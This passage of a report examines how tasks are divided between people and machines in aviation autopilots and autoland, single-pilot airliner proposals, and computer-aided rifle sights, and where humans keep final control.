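# Human-machine teaming in high-stakes tasks: what is delegated to machines and where people keep final control

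## How a task is divided between a person and a machine

In human-machine teaming, a person and a machine each do part of one task, and each affects the other's part. An airline pilot sets an altitude on the autopilot, which moves the controls to reach it. A shooter picks out a target through a computer-aided rifle sight, which works out where the rifle must point. A trader enters how much to buy, and a trading algorithm (a program that places orders on a market) works out when to send each order. In hospitals, software may mark a suspicious patch on a scan before a radiologist reads the scan.

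A task is high-stakes when a mistake can do severe harm, when there is little time to catch the mistake, and when nobody can undo the act. Firing a bullet has all of these features. An order on a stock exchange rarely injures anyone, but it can cost a firm a great deal of money within seconds, and the firm usually has to honour the trade once another party has accepted the order. An airliner's crew has minutes to deal with most problems in cruise, but only seconds just above the runway. Shortage of time is a reason to give an act to a machine, which reacts faster than a person, but if nobody can undo the act, that is a reason to have a person check it first, which takes time.

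Engineers and psychologists use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a task go to the person and which to the machine.

### The four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a widely used description of how a task can be divided between a person and a machine. It covers automation in general and splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

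Suppose a hospital uses machines to help manage a diabetic patient's insulin. A sensor measures the patient's blood sugar (gathering), software forecasts how it will change (analysis), the software or a nurse chooses a dose (choice), and a pump or a nurse delivers it (action). Each stage can be automated to different degrees. At the choice stage, the software could list several doses, recommend one, choose one unless the nurse objects within half a minute, or choose one without asking. In each case, the hospital could still have the nurse give the injection.

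A single score for how automated a system is would hide which stages of a task the machine performs and which the person performs. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a partly automated combat task in which the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. The computer did almost all of the information gathering and analysis, and only the pilot could act on the results. But a pilot deciding whether to fire relies partly on the computer's description of the situation, and can correct that description only if another source of information is available. Leaving the decision to a person therefore gives that person less control than it seems to when the machine performs all the earlier stages.

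### Fitts's list and its critics

The four stages help a designer describe how a task is divided, but they do not by themselves settle who should do what. The classic attempt to settle this came half a century earlier, in a plan for research on American air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared people with the machines of their day and made eleven statements, six in favour of people and five in favour of machines.

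| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Reasoning deductively, which includes computing |
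| Reasoning inductively, from many cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The ten psychologists admitted that some of these entries rested on measurements and others on little more than informed opinion. Speed was one of the measured entries. In a 1947 experiment they cite, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls. The psychologists argued less rigorously for human judgement, saying that an experienced controller facing an emergency unlike any earlier one can still draw on partly similar cases, which no machine of 1951 could do.

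The list later became known as MABA-MABA, from "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At" (*The ironies of human factors*, 2025). Taken literally, it means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the person.

Some entries in the Fitts list have aged, as Fitts and colleagues expected when they warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list, but notes that computers could by then beat people at recognising faces under certain conditions, and that machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Myths versus facts automation why we humans will still matter* still recommends that designers divide tasks by the strengths of each partner, but it lists storing data for a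 long time as a strength of machines, whereas Fitts and colleagues listed long-term storage as a human strength.

De Winter and Dodou defend the general idea of Fitts's list. They treat it as a theory that explains which functions people have already automated, rather than as a guide for engineers, and they argue that it captures the main regularity, that people automate what machines do better. But if an entry can move to the machine column whenever machines improve, the remaining rule is one that few would dispute and that settles no hard case. De Winter and Dodou report that Fitts himself later called the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading", in 1962.

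Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, raise a deeper objection, which would hold even if every entry in the list were correct. They argue that the list treats automation as a substitution, as if a designer could give one piece of a person's work to a machine and leave everything else unchanged. In their view, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. An autopilot, for example, takes over steering but gives the pilot new work, such as setting it, keeping track of what it is doing and staying able to fly without it.

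The 1951 report itself contains good examples of this effect. Controllers had begun to use new boards for tracking flights, and in most centres the layout kept the controller's assistant from seeing what the controller was doing. The assistant could no longer help with much of the work and, worse, no longer learned the job by watching it, so Fitts and colleagues thought the aviation authority might soon have to open special schools. They also noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand, and they doubted that people could watch an automatic machine for hours and then take over when it broke down. They therefore knew that a change of equipment changes the human job, although the eleven statements in their list do not cover this.

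Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of who does what. De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of partnership do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function. They seem right on this point, because somebody still has to decide what the trigger is connected to. But Dekker and Woods's objection does refute the idea that designers can reassign functions without changing the person's work. Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted both points. They wrote that automation changes human activity instead of merely supplanting it, and they still offered their stages as a basis for deciding what to automate. In practice, this means dividing the task and then examining whatever is left for the person as a new job, with its own demands on skill and attention.

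Another gap, more important for high-stakes work, is that the list compares only performance. De Winter and Dodou note that it leaves out social values and the organisation around the task, among other things. A law that requires a person to order a shot may rest on reasons unrelated to whether the person or the machine aims better.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of authority over machines usually describe the person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until that person approves each act. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. A person who neither approves the machine's acts nor watches it is out of the loop. With the insulin pump, the nurse is in the loop if every dose requires the nurse to press a button, on the loop if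 the nurse watches the pump and can stop it when a dose looks wrong, and out of the loop if the pump runs overnight with nobody at the screen.

The idea is older than these terms. Fitts and colleagues described four possible futures for air traffic control: a fully automatic system, an automatic system that people monitor, a partly automatic system in which people routinely perform certain critical functions, and a system in which people do most of the critical work with help from better displays and computers. They listed these only to show the range and could not say which would come about.

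The labels are useful but coarse, because which one applies depends on what counts as one act. A captain who engages the autopilot for a climb has approved the climb but none of the small control movements that make it up, so the captain is in the loop for the manoeuvre and on the loop for the movements. The labels also leave open whether the person has enough knowledge or time to do anything useful. Someone who needs a second and a half to begin to react cannot usefully be on the loop of a process that finishes in a tenth of a second, even if that is their official role. People who call for "meaningful human control" over weapons are responding to this problem. They want a person's part in the decision to be informed and effective, not merely formal.

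### The four powers of final control

Final control can be divided into four powers: setting limits beforehand, approving an act, interrupting it, and answering for it afterwards. This division is the report's own, and it is more useful than treating final control as one thing that a person either has or lacks, as people often do. Different people can hold the four powers, and each power needs something different to work.

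Limits are set before the machine starts. Setting them takes foresight, because someone has to imagine what could go wrong, but they work at any speed. For example, a program can check an order against a maximum size much faster than a trader can read it. Approval happens at the moment of the act and needs both time and information. Interruption works only if someone notices the trouble while there is still something left to stop. Answering for an act means explaining it and bearing the legal or professional consequences. This power comes after the event and requires no ability to change it, so it can be separated from the other three, and an organisation can hold a person responsible for something they could not have prevented.

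A person is "in the loop" if they must approve a machine's actions and "on the loop" if they can interrupt them. These terms don't cover setting the machine's limits beforehand or answering for its behaviour afterwards, so "out of the loop" can suggest that nobody controls a machine even when someone has set its limits and will have to explain what it does. As the time available shrinks, approval becomes impractical first and interruption soon after, so control depends mainly on the limits.

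The table compares the autopilot, the rifle sight and the trading algorithm by stage and by power. Its entries describe typical designs, and individual products differ. The three differ most in the approval row. A shooter approves a single shot and a crew approves a manoeuvre, while a trading firm approves a program, which may then send many orders that no person sees beforehand.

| | Autopilot | Computer-aided rifle sight | Trading algorithm |
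|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage: gathering information** | Sensors measure height, speed and heading; the crew watch the weather and listen to air traffic control | The shooter finds the target; sensors measure its distance and follow it | The program reads prices and orders from the market |
| **Stage: analysing it** | The computer compares the actual path with the selected one; the crew judge the wider situation | The computer works out the aiming point; the shooter judges what the target is | The program estimates what an order would cost or earn |
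| **Stage: choosing** | The crew choose the route, height and mode; the computer selects the control movements | The shooter chooses the target and whether to fire | People choose the strategy or the total quantity; the program selects the price, size and moment of each order |
| **Stage: acting** | Motors move the controls | The shooter pulls the trigger; in some designs the computer delays the shot until the aim is right | The program sends the order |
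| **Power: setting limits** | The manufacturer builds in limits; the crew set targets within them | Commanders issue rules for opening fire; the designer fixes what the sight can do | The firm sets pre-trade controls, which check each order automatically before it reaches the market |
| **Power: approving** | The crew, for each mode or manoeuvre | The shooter, for each shot | The firm, for the program as a whole; seldom for a single order |
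| **Power: interrupting** | The crew disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand | The shooter lets go of the trigger, but only before the shot | Staff stop the program or use a kill function, which cancels all of the firm's unexecuted orders at once |
| **Power: answering** | The captain, the airline and the manufacturer, each for their own part | The shooter and the commander | The firm and the staff whom it has put in charge |

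## How an autopilot flies an aircraft and what stays with the crew

According to the lay summary in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, an autopilot can hold a set altitude, follow a route, maintain speed or track an approach to a runway, but only with information the pilot has entered. Engineers build these functions from nested control loops, in which a computer repeatedly measures a value, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference.

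### The control loops

The inner loop holds the aircraft's attitude, meaning how far the nose points above or below the horizon (pitch) and how far the wings tilt (bank). Gyroscopes measure both angles many times a second. When the nose is below its target, the computer moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, to raise the nose. The computer also measures how fast the nose is rising and eases off early so the nose doesn't swing past the target and back.

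The outer loop holds altitude, heading and speed by setting targets for the inner loop. If the aircraft is too low, the outer loop sets a slightly higher pitch for the inner loop to hold. If the aircraft has to turn right, the outer loop sets a bank to the right until the aircraft reaches the new heading. The autothrottle usually controls speed by adjusting engine power.

The flight management computer stores the route as a list of positions, with heights and speeds for some of them, and passes the next target to the outer loop. The crew load the route before departure and change it when the weather or a controller requires it. They can also bypass it by dialling a heading or altitude on a panel in front of them.

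Suppose an airliner is cruising at 450 knots (about 760 feet per second) with its autopilot set to hold 35,000 feet, and sinking air leaves it 100 feet low. The steps below are typical, but the settings are illustrative because each manufacturer tunes its own.

1. The outer loop sets 5 feet per minute of climb for every foot of error. An error of 100 feet gives 500 feet per minute, or 8.3 feet per second.
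2. To rise 8.3 feet while moving forward 760, the aircraft's path must tilt upwards by 8.3/760 of a radian, about 0.63 degrees. If level flight needed a pitch of 2.5 degrees, the new target is about 3.1.
3. The inner loop applies one degree of elevator per degree of pitch error, less half a degree for every degree per second at which the nose is already rising. It starts with 0.63 degrees of elevator. Once the nose has risen 0.4 degrees and is moving at 0.4 degrees per second, the formula gives 0.23 − 0.20 = 0.03, so the elevator is almost back to neutral before the nose arrives.
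4. The autothrottle adds a little power, because climbing would otherwise slow the aircraft.

As the aircraft climbs, the error shrinks and so does the climb rate. The error after $t$ seconds is about $100 \cdot \exp(-t/12)$ feet.

| Seconds after the start | Feet below target | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Extra pitch (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 37 | 184 | 0.23 |
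| 24 | 14 | 68 | 0.09 |
| 36 | 5 | 25 | 0.03 |

This works only because the inner loop is much faster than the outer one. The inner loop settles on a new pitch within a second or two, while the altitude takes half a minute to settle. If both loops ran at the same speed, the aircraft would tend to overshoot its target altitude and rise and fall around it. Real autopilots also add a correction that grows for as long as an error lasts, because steady sinking air would otherwise keep the aircraft slightly below its target altitude.

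The crew select a mode, which determines what each control loop does. In one mode the autopilot holds a chosen rate of descent, and in another it holds a chosen angle of descent, so a number that is safe in one mode can be deadly in the other. The Air Current, an aviation news site, gives confusion between these modes as the likely cause of the crash of Air Inter Flight 148, an early Airbus A320, which killed 87 people in 1992. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is roughly 800 feet per minute at approach speed. In the other mode, the same two digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The control loops could not detect the mistake because 3,300 feet per minute was a valid target.

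### Automatic landing

Airliners have landed automatically for decades, so the claim in SlashGear's summary that a traditional autopilot cannot land an aircraft is wrong for them, though it is true of most light aircraft.

For the approach, the autopilot follows two radio beams from the airport's instrument landing system instead of altitude and heading targets. A transmitter beyond the far end of the runway marks the centreline, and another beside the touchdown area marks a downward slope, usually of 3 degrees. Each sends two overlapping signals that carry different tones. When the aircraft is on the beam, its receiver picks up both tones equally, and when it drifts off it, one tone grows stronger. The autopilot steers to reduce the difference.

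On a 3-degree slope at 140 knots, an airliner sinks at about 12 feet per second, which is too fast for a normal touchdown. Just above the runway, the autopilot must therefore raise the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. An ordinary altimeter, which measures air pressure, can be wrong by tens of feet, so the autopilot uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. From about 50 feet, the autopilot sets the rate of descent according to height. A simple rule would be 2 feet per second plus a fifth of the height in feet, which gives 12 feet per second at 50 feet, 7 at 25 feet and 2 at touchdown. The autothrottle closes the throttles during the flare, and after touchdown many systems keep the aircraft on the runway centreline as it slows.

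A fault late in an automatic landing leaves almost no time for repair, so designers duplicate the equipment. With two channels, each with its own sensors and computer, the system can detect a disagreement but often cannot identify the faulty channel. Both channels then disconnect, leaving the aircraft steady, and a pilot must land by hand or climb away. Engineers call this design fail-passive. It needs a decision height, commonly 50 feet, at which the pilot must be able to see enough of the runway to continue. A fail-operational system has a third channel, or two pairs of channels that each check themselves, so it can disconnect the faulty part and finish the landing. The rules can allow aircraft with this equipment to land with no decision height.

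The equipment is expensive, and The Air Current reports that the standards require double or triple redundancy in autopilots, radio altimeters and navigation equipment, as well as suitably equipped airports. For large airliners, the general target is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours.

In the lowest visibility, the autopilot flies the landing because a pilot can see too little to do it. An aircraft at 140 knots covers 72 metres a second, so if fog hides everything beyond 75 metres, the pilot sees each piece of runway only about a second before reaching it. Pilots in the 1947 blindfold experiment took 1.55 seconds to react, and in that time an airliner on the glide slope sinks almost 20 feet. The autopilot uses radio beams and a radio altimeter, which fog does not affect in the same way. The crew still watch for warnings and can break off the landing.

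The case for automatic landing in dense fog rests on the limits of what a pilot can see and how fast a pilot can react. Direct comparisons with hand-flown landings in such fog are hard to find because the rules do not let pilots land there by eye alone. In clear weather the machine has less of an advantage, and airline pilots still make most landings by hand. Automatic landings also usually have tighter wind limits. Phil Straub, an executive at the avionics maker Garmin, told The Air Current that crosswinds gave his engineers particular trouble because pilots compensate by intuition that is difficult to turn into software.

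### What the crew keep

A flight management computer guides the aircraft towards whichever airport the crew enter, even if that airport has just closed. The crew choose the airport by weighing weather, fuel, runway length and the reason for landing, and people can reasonably disagree about the best choice.

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine two-pilot crews through the same scenario in an Airbus A350 simulator. On a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger fell ill off Portugal while the weather at Lisbon worsened until the airport closed. Four crews diverted to Seville, two to Gran Canaria, and one each to Faro, Porto Santo and Rabat. One crew picked a nearby airport without fully considering that its medical care was poor. The range of choices shows that the data alone determine little of the decision. It does not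 show that most crews chose badly, since several of the airports may have been acceptable.

The crew also has to handle unusual failures. In a second simulated flight, from Munich to San Francisco, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. The autopilot kept working, but the pilots had to work through the checklists and calculate how much runway they now needed. Three of the nine crews left the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft on the runway, out of that calculation. The nearby runways then appeared too short, and these crews accepted about an hour of extra flying to reach London, despite a red warning to land as soon as possible. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether the omission was deliberate, but they recommended that the aircraft transfer its failures to the landing calculator automatically. The pilots would still have to decide whether a longer runway justified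 another hour in a damaged aircraft.

In the United States, section 91.3 of the Federal Aviation Regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, that pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask for a written report afterwards. A captain can therefore disconnect the autopilot, refuse a controller's instruction that would endanger the aircraft, or overrule the other pilot. Some airliners restrict what a pilot can command near the edge of safe flight, but the crew still chooses the destination.

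The rule shapes what crews do even when the captain is absent. In the simulator, the captain was always on a break when the trouble started. One first officer said later that a diversion was not his decision, and several captains insisted on going through the choice again when they returned, because they were responsible for the flight. The rule can slow a decision, but it also means everyone knows who decides when the crew, the airline and a controller disagree. It would still serve that purpose even if a computer chose airports better than captains do. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot to take a small cargo aircraft from taxi to landing, told The Air Current that it expects the pilot in command to move to the ground once nobody is on board.

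### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over nearly everything an autopilot leaves to an airline crew, including the choice of airport. Garmin designed it for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. The 1999 crash of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart inspired the system. The cabin had lost pressure, and the pilots stopped answering controllers nearly four hours before the plane hit the ground.

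A pilot or passenger can start the system with one button, or it can start by itself, for example after a sustained automatic descent following a loss of cabin pressure. It first steadies the aircraft or climbs away from terrain. It then chooses an airport using data on runways, wind and rain, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Throughout, it broadcasts the aircraft's position and intentions by radio. The FAA certified the system in 2020.

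On 20 December 2025, a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, it suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent system and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland picked Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed there at about 2:20 p.m. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that Garmin called it the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency.

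The announcement was wrong, since both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system on. Their company's chief executive said they were in cloud and ice over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could only have the system fully on or fully off. He said they were ready to take over by hand. The Air Current reported that the pilots themselves had not spoken publicly.

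Their choice did not fit the assumptions behind the certification. The FAA-approved flight manual supplement for this aircraft limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although the FAA says that partial incapacitation is enough. King Air Magazine describes the system as a tool for other emergencies too, but the supplement does not support that use. Buffalo River relied instead on the pilot's emergency authority under section 91.3.

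Garmin had argued for lower reliability standards than those for airliner landing systems because an aircraft without a working pilot will probably crash anyway. Suppose an emergency system failed once in a thousand landings. It would save almost everyone on an aircraft whose only pilot had collapsed, but it would be far more dangerous than two healthy pilots on an ordinary flight. The Colorado crew were somewhere between these cases, and nobody has a figure for how well two pilots in oxygen masks would have managed in the same ice and terrain. Their decision looks defensible on the operator's account, but one safe landing is not enough to tell whether it was the better option.

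The pilots kept the legal power to interrupt Autoland, but they had little information to guide them in using it. The manual supplement only outlines the system and does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Garmin had designed the screen for frightened passengers, to keep their hands off the controls, and gave less thought to what a conscious pilot would need.

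There is a reasonable case for this design. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation certification, told The Air Current that automating every task in a function is generally safer because it reduces the errors that arise when people and machines interact. But that benefit depends on people not intervening, and in Colorado two trained pilots were at the controls. Letting pilots correct the incapacitation message and retune the radio would have helped this crew without requiring any action from an unconscious one.

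AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* carried a statement from the FAA that it was investigating the event, and the headline also names the National Transportation Safety Board. Neither agency appears to have published findings by October 2026. Garmin has said it will learn from the event, and the FAA has said changes to training and procedures might follow. By mid-October, Autoland had spread to more than 2,500 aircraft across more than 15 models, according to Walsh (2026) in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

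### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Airliners have fail-operational landing systems and autopilots that can fly for hours, which raises the question of whether both pilots need to be in the cockpit all the time. European rules require two pilots on every turbojet airliner. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to review whether one pilot might be enough.

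The nearer-term proposal is called extended minimum-crew operations. One pilot would fly alone in cruise for up to two and a half hours while the other slept, and both would be present for take-off and landing. European guidance already lets one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control.

EASA commissioned a study from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The resulting *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares how two pilots and one pilot would deal with situations that might arise in cruise, from a radio call to an engine fire. It draws on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment examined sleepiness and boredom in an A320 simulator. The other was the A350 trial with the ill passenger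 and the failed hydraulics.

The second pilot proved hard to replace in several ways. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match another pilot's judgement. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A sudden loss of pressure like the one in Colorado would be worse at airliner altitudes. At 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

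The other difficulty is that a lone pilot has no colleague to check his work. In the A350 trial, one pilot chose an airport without realising that it had closed, and noticed the error only while explaining the plan to his returning colleague. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot during the hydraulic failure and found out when an alert sounded. Three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload during that failure between 8 and 10 out of 10. The returning pilot was supposed to sit for 15 minutes without acting, to allow for grogginess, but in six of the nine crews he did not fully follow this rule. It may be unworkable when the captain is the one waiting.

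Some of the results were more favourable to the proposal. Crews in the A320 simulator handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, and with the autopilot available, most A350 pilots coped with the medical emergency without a heavy workload. However, the trials were small, and the "resting" pilots in the A350 trial had waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping. Above all, the manufacturers had not supplied details of the new systems meant to make up for the missing pilot, so the study tested the proposal largely without the equipment it depends on.

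EASA therefore concludes only that, with the current cockpit design and within the limits of the research, "an equivalent level of safety" between this kind of flying and two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is a weaker finding than proof that the proposal is dangerous, but it is enough for a regulator to refuse to remove an existing safeguard, because those who want the change have to show that it is safe.

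Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, took it to mean that the idea had stalled for now, according to FLYER. Its president, Tanja Harter, had been warier when EASA revised its safety plan for 2025. In a Politico story relayed by Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, she warned that the concept was still alive and that manufacturers and some airlines would keep pressing for it. The unions also have jobs to protect, but the study's findings on fatigue and cross-checking do not rely on the unions' claims.

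The manufacturers made most of their case before the study. They argued that cockpits are already so automated that one pilot can manage long stretches of cruise while the other rests. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research. Supporters also cite savings and a pilot shortage, since long flights now carry three or four pilots. Rutten and colleagues doubted the savings, which would depend on regulators extending the hours that two pilots may work, and found no sign of such a change. Pilots in the A350 trial thought longer hours could be dangerous. If a flight could legally reach its destination only when the rest periods went to plan, waking a colleague might mean abandoning the flight, so a lone pilot might wait too long before asking for help.

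In a European Cockpit Association survey published on 27 October 2026, 76.8 per cent of 7,200 airline pilots reported at least one microsleep (a lapse into sleep lasting seconds) while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks, according to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026). The figure is self-reported, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. If it is anywhere near right, a second pilot is often the reason a microsleep does no harm, but it also suggests that planned sleep in flight could be worth having.

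The two-pilot rule remains in force. EASA has shifted its rule-making towards what it calls the smart cockpit, with equipment that reduces pilots' workload and monitors their alertness. It wants airlines to use this equipment with two pilots first, and will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show a safety benefit.

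## How a computer-aided rifle sight aims and what the shooter decides

Engineers call a computer-aided rifle sight a fire control system. Its sensors and computer work out where the weapon must point and, in some designs, when to release the shot. Its job is narrower than an autopilot's, but a bullet can't be recalled, whereas an airliner that drifts off its landing beam can climb away and try again. How much the sight helps depends on which errors it removes.

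### Why long shots miss

US Army analysts describe a rifle's accuracy with an error budget, which lists the things that push a bullet off its target and gives the typical size of each as a standard deviation. The actual error is smaller than that about two-thirds of the time. *Sniper Weapon Fire Control Error Budget Analysis* (Von Wahlde and Metz, 1999) contains an error budget for sniper rifles, prepared as part of a study for US Special Operations Command.

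A bullet falls as it flies, so a shooter who misjudges the range hits high or low. Wind pushes the bullet sideways. The rifle also moves a little as the shooter aims. Cartridges vary slightly, so shots scatter even when the rifle is clamped in a rest.

Wind is the hardest of these to judge, because it can change several times between the rifle and the target. A sniper's partner, the spotter, estimates it from moving leaves, dust and the shimmer of hot air. Von Wahlde and Metz put the error of that estimate at 5 miles per hour and thought the real error was probably larger. One of their reasons came from an earlier sight with a wind gauge on the rifle. Shooters could replace the measured wind with their own estimate, and they asked for a choice of 0, 5, 10 or 15 miles per hour.

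The analysts assume that the errors are independent, meaning that a bad wind estimate does not make a bad range estimate more likely. Independent errors partly cancel, since a gust to the left may meet a wobble to the right. The total is therefore less than their sum:

$$s = \sqrt{s_{\text{range}}^2 + s_{\text{wind}}^2 + s_{\text{aim}}^2 + s_{\text{ammunition}}^2}$$

Squaring the errors gives the largest one most of the weight. An error four times as large as another adds sixteen times as much to the sum under the square root.

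### From errors to the chance of a hit

Knapp and Pfleger (1991), in *Fire Control Analysis of Selected Crew Served Weapons*, modelled the points of impact as a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the target. If the spread $s$ is the same sideways and vertically, the probability per unit of area at a distance $x$ from the centre is $\exp(-x^2/2s^2)/(2\pi s^2)$. A thin ring at that distance has a circumference of $2\pi x$. Adding up the rings from the centre to the edge of a disc of radius $r$ gives the chance of hitting it:

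$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

When the spread equals the radius, the chance is about 39 per cent.

Suppose the target is a disc with a radius of 25 centimetres, and the errors at that distance are 40 centimetres for wind, 15 for range, 12 for ammunition and 10 for aim. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each error acts equally in both directions. The total spread is the square root of 1,600 + 225 + 144 + 100, or about 45 centimetres.

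| Change to the errors | Total spread (cm) | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 14.0% |
| Remove the aiming error | 44.4 | 14.7% |
| Remove the aiming and range errors | 41.8 | 16.4% |
| Halve the wind error | 29.5 | 30.2% |
| Remove the wind error | 21.7 | 48.6% |
| Remove the wind and aiming errors | 19.2 | 57.1% |

A perfectly steady aim adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a hit while the wind error remains, but more than eight once that error is gone. A designer who removes the easy errors first may therefore see little improvement until the large wind error is removed too.

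The Army's calculations follow the same pattern with more realistic inputs. Von Wahlde and Metz compared three sets of equipment on the same rifle, an M24 firing .300 Winchester Magnum ammunition at a target the size of a crouching man. The unaided team had an ordinary telescopic sight and a laser range finder, and estimated the wind by eye. The second team had a laser wind sensor and a better range finder, but the spotter still called out the correction. With full fire control, a computer updated the aiming point for every shot and steadied the image, but the shooter still fired.

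| Distance | Unaided team | With wind sensor | With full fire control | Ammunition scatter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 75% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 700 m | 20% | 39% | 58% | 96% |
| 900 m | 6% | 19% | 32% | 77% |

At 700 metres, removing the unaided team's range error would raise its chance of a hit only from 20 to 27 per cent, while removing its wind error would raise it to 35 per cent. Full fire control does better than a separate wind sensor partly because it is faster. The wind can change between the spotter's correction and the sniper's shot, and a computer that measures the wind for each shot avoids most of that delay.

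These are calculated chances, and the calculation overstates the shooter's accuracy. Von Wahlde and Metz assumed an aiming error of 0.1 mil, roughly 10 centimetres at 1,000 metres, which suits a highly trained sniper in calm conditions. They took the figure from Weaver's *System Error Budgets, Target Distributions and Hitting Performance Estimates for General-Purpose Rifles* (1990), which gives 0.3 to 0.8 mil for entry-level military snipers. An error of 0.8 mil would lower the calculated unaided chance at 700 metres from 20 to about 10 per cent. Even Weaver's figures come from peacetime shooting, mostly at bull's-eyes at known distances, and he doubted that any peacetime experiment could reproduce the stress of combat.

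The Army's analysts also disagreed about how much a computer would help. Knapp and Pfleger calculated that it would raise a heavy machine gun's chance of hitting a vehicle at 1,000 metres at least once in five shots from 37 per cent with iron sights to 84 per cent. For sniper rifles they expected "only a slight improvement" over the existing sights, probably in part because they assumed larger errors that no sight could correct. For instance, they allowed 0.3 mil for imperfect matching of the sight to the rifle, while Von Wahlde and Metz allowed 0.05 or less. By the rule of squares, removing other errors improves accuracy little when a large one remains.

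Weaver concluded that wind and range hardly matter for ordinary riflemen, because they shoot at shorter distances and their aiming error is larger than the error from either. A sight for them should therefore focus on aim and on any movement of the target.

### How the shooter and the computer share the shot

In the Army's 1999 design, the computer showed where to aim and the shooter chose when to fire. In a later system from TrackingPoint, a Texas company, the shooter still selects the target and commits to firing, but the computer chooses the moment. According to Army Technology, the shooter marks a target in the scope, and the computer tracks it and calculates where the bullet would land. The shooter then squeezes the trigger, but the rifle fires only when the predicted point of impact matches the mark.

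Releasing the shot at the calculated moment removes most of the error from a wandering aim or a jerked trigger, but not the largest error at long distance, which comes from misjudging the wind. Army Technology lists crosswind among the conditions the computer took into account, but The Washington Times (2014) reported that the shooter had to supply the wind speed. If the shooter gets it wrong, a perfectly timed shot can still miss.

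Smart Shooter, an Israeli company, makes SMASH sights, which fit on ordinary military rifles. Wasserbly (2023) describes software that finds possible targets in the image and draws a box around each one. The shooter selects one and locks on, and the sight then allows a shot only when the rifle is pointing correctly, which for a moving target means ahead of it.

Published descriptions differ on whether the soldier or the sight acts last. Forces News' *New intelligent sighting system lets British forces SMASH aerial drones* describes a sight that blocks the trigger until it has a firing solution, which leaves the final act to the soldier. In Forces News' *Airborne soldiers do some smart shooting with new sight*, a lance corporal who had trained with the sight said that soldiers still squeeze the trigger, but the computer then releases the shot when it calculates the best chance of hitting.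 Blocking the trigger lets the sight prevent a badly aimed shot. In the lance corporal's account, the sight also controls when the shot is fired, so there can be a delay between the soldier's decision and the shot.

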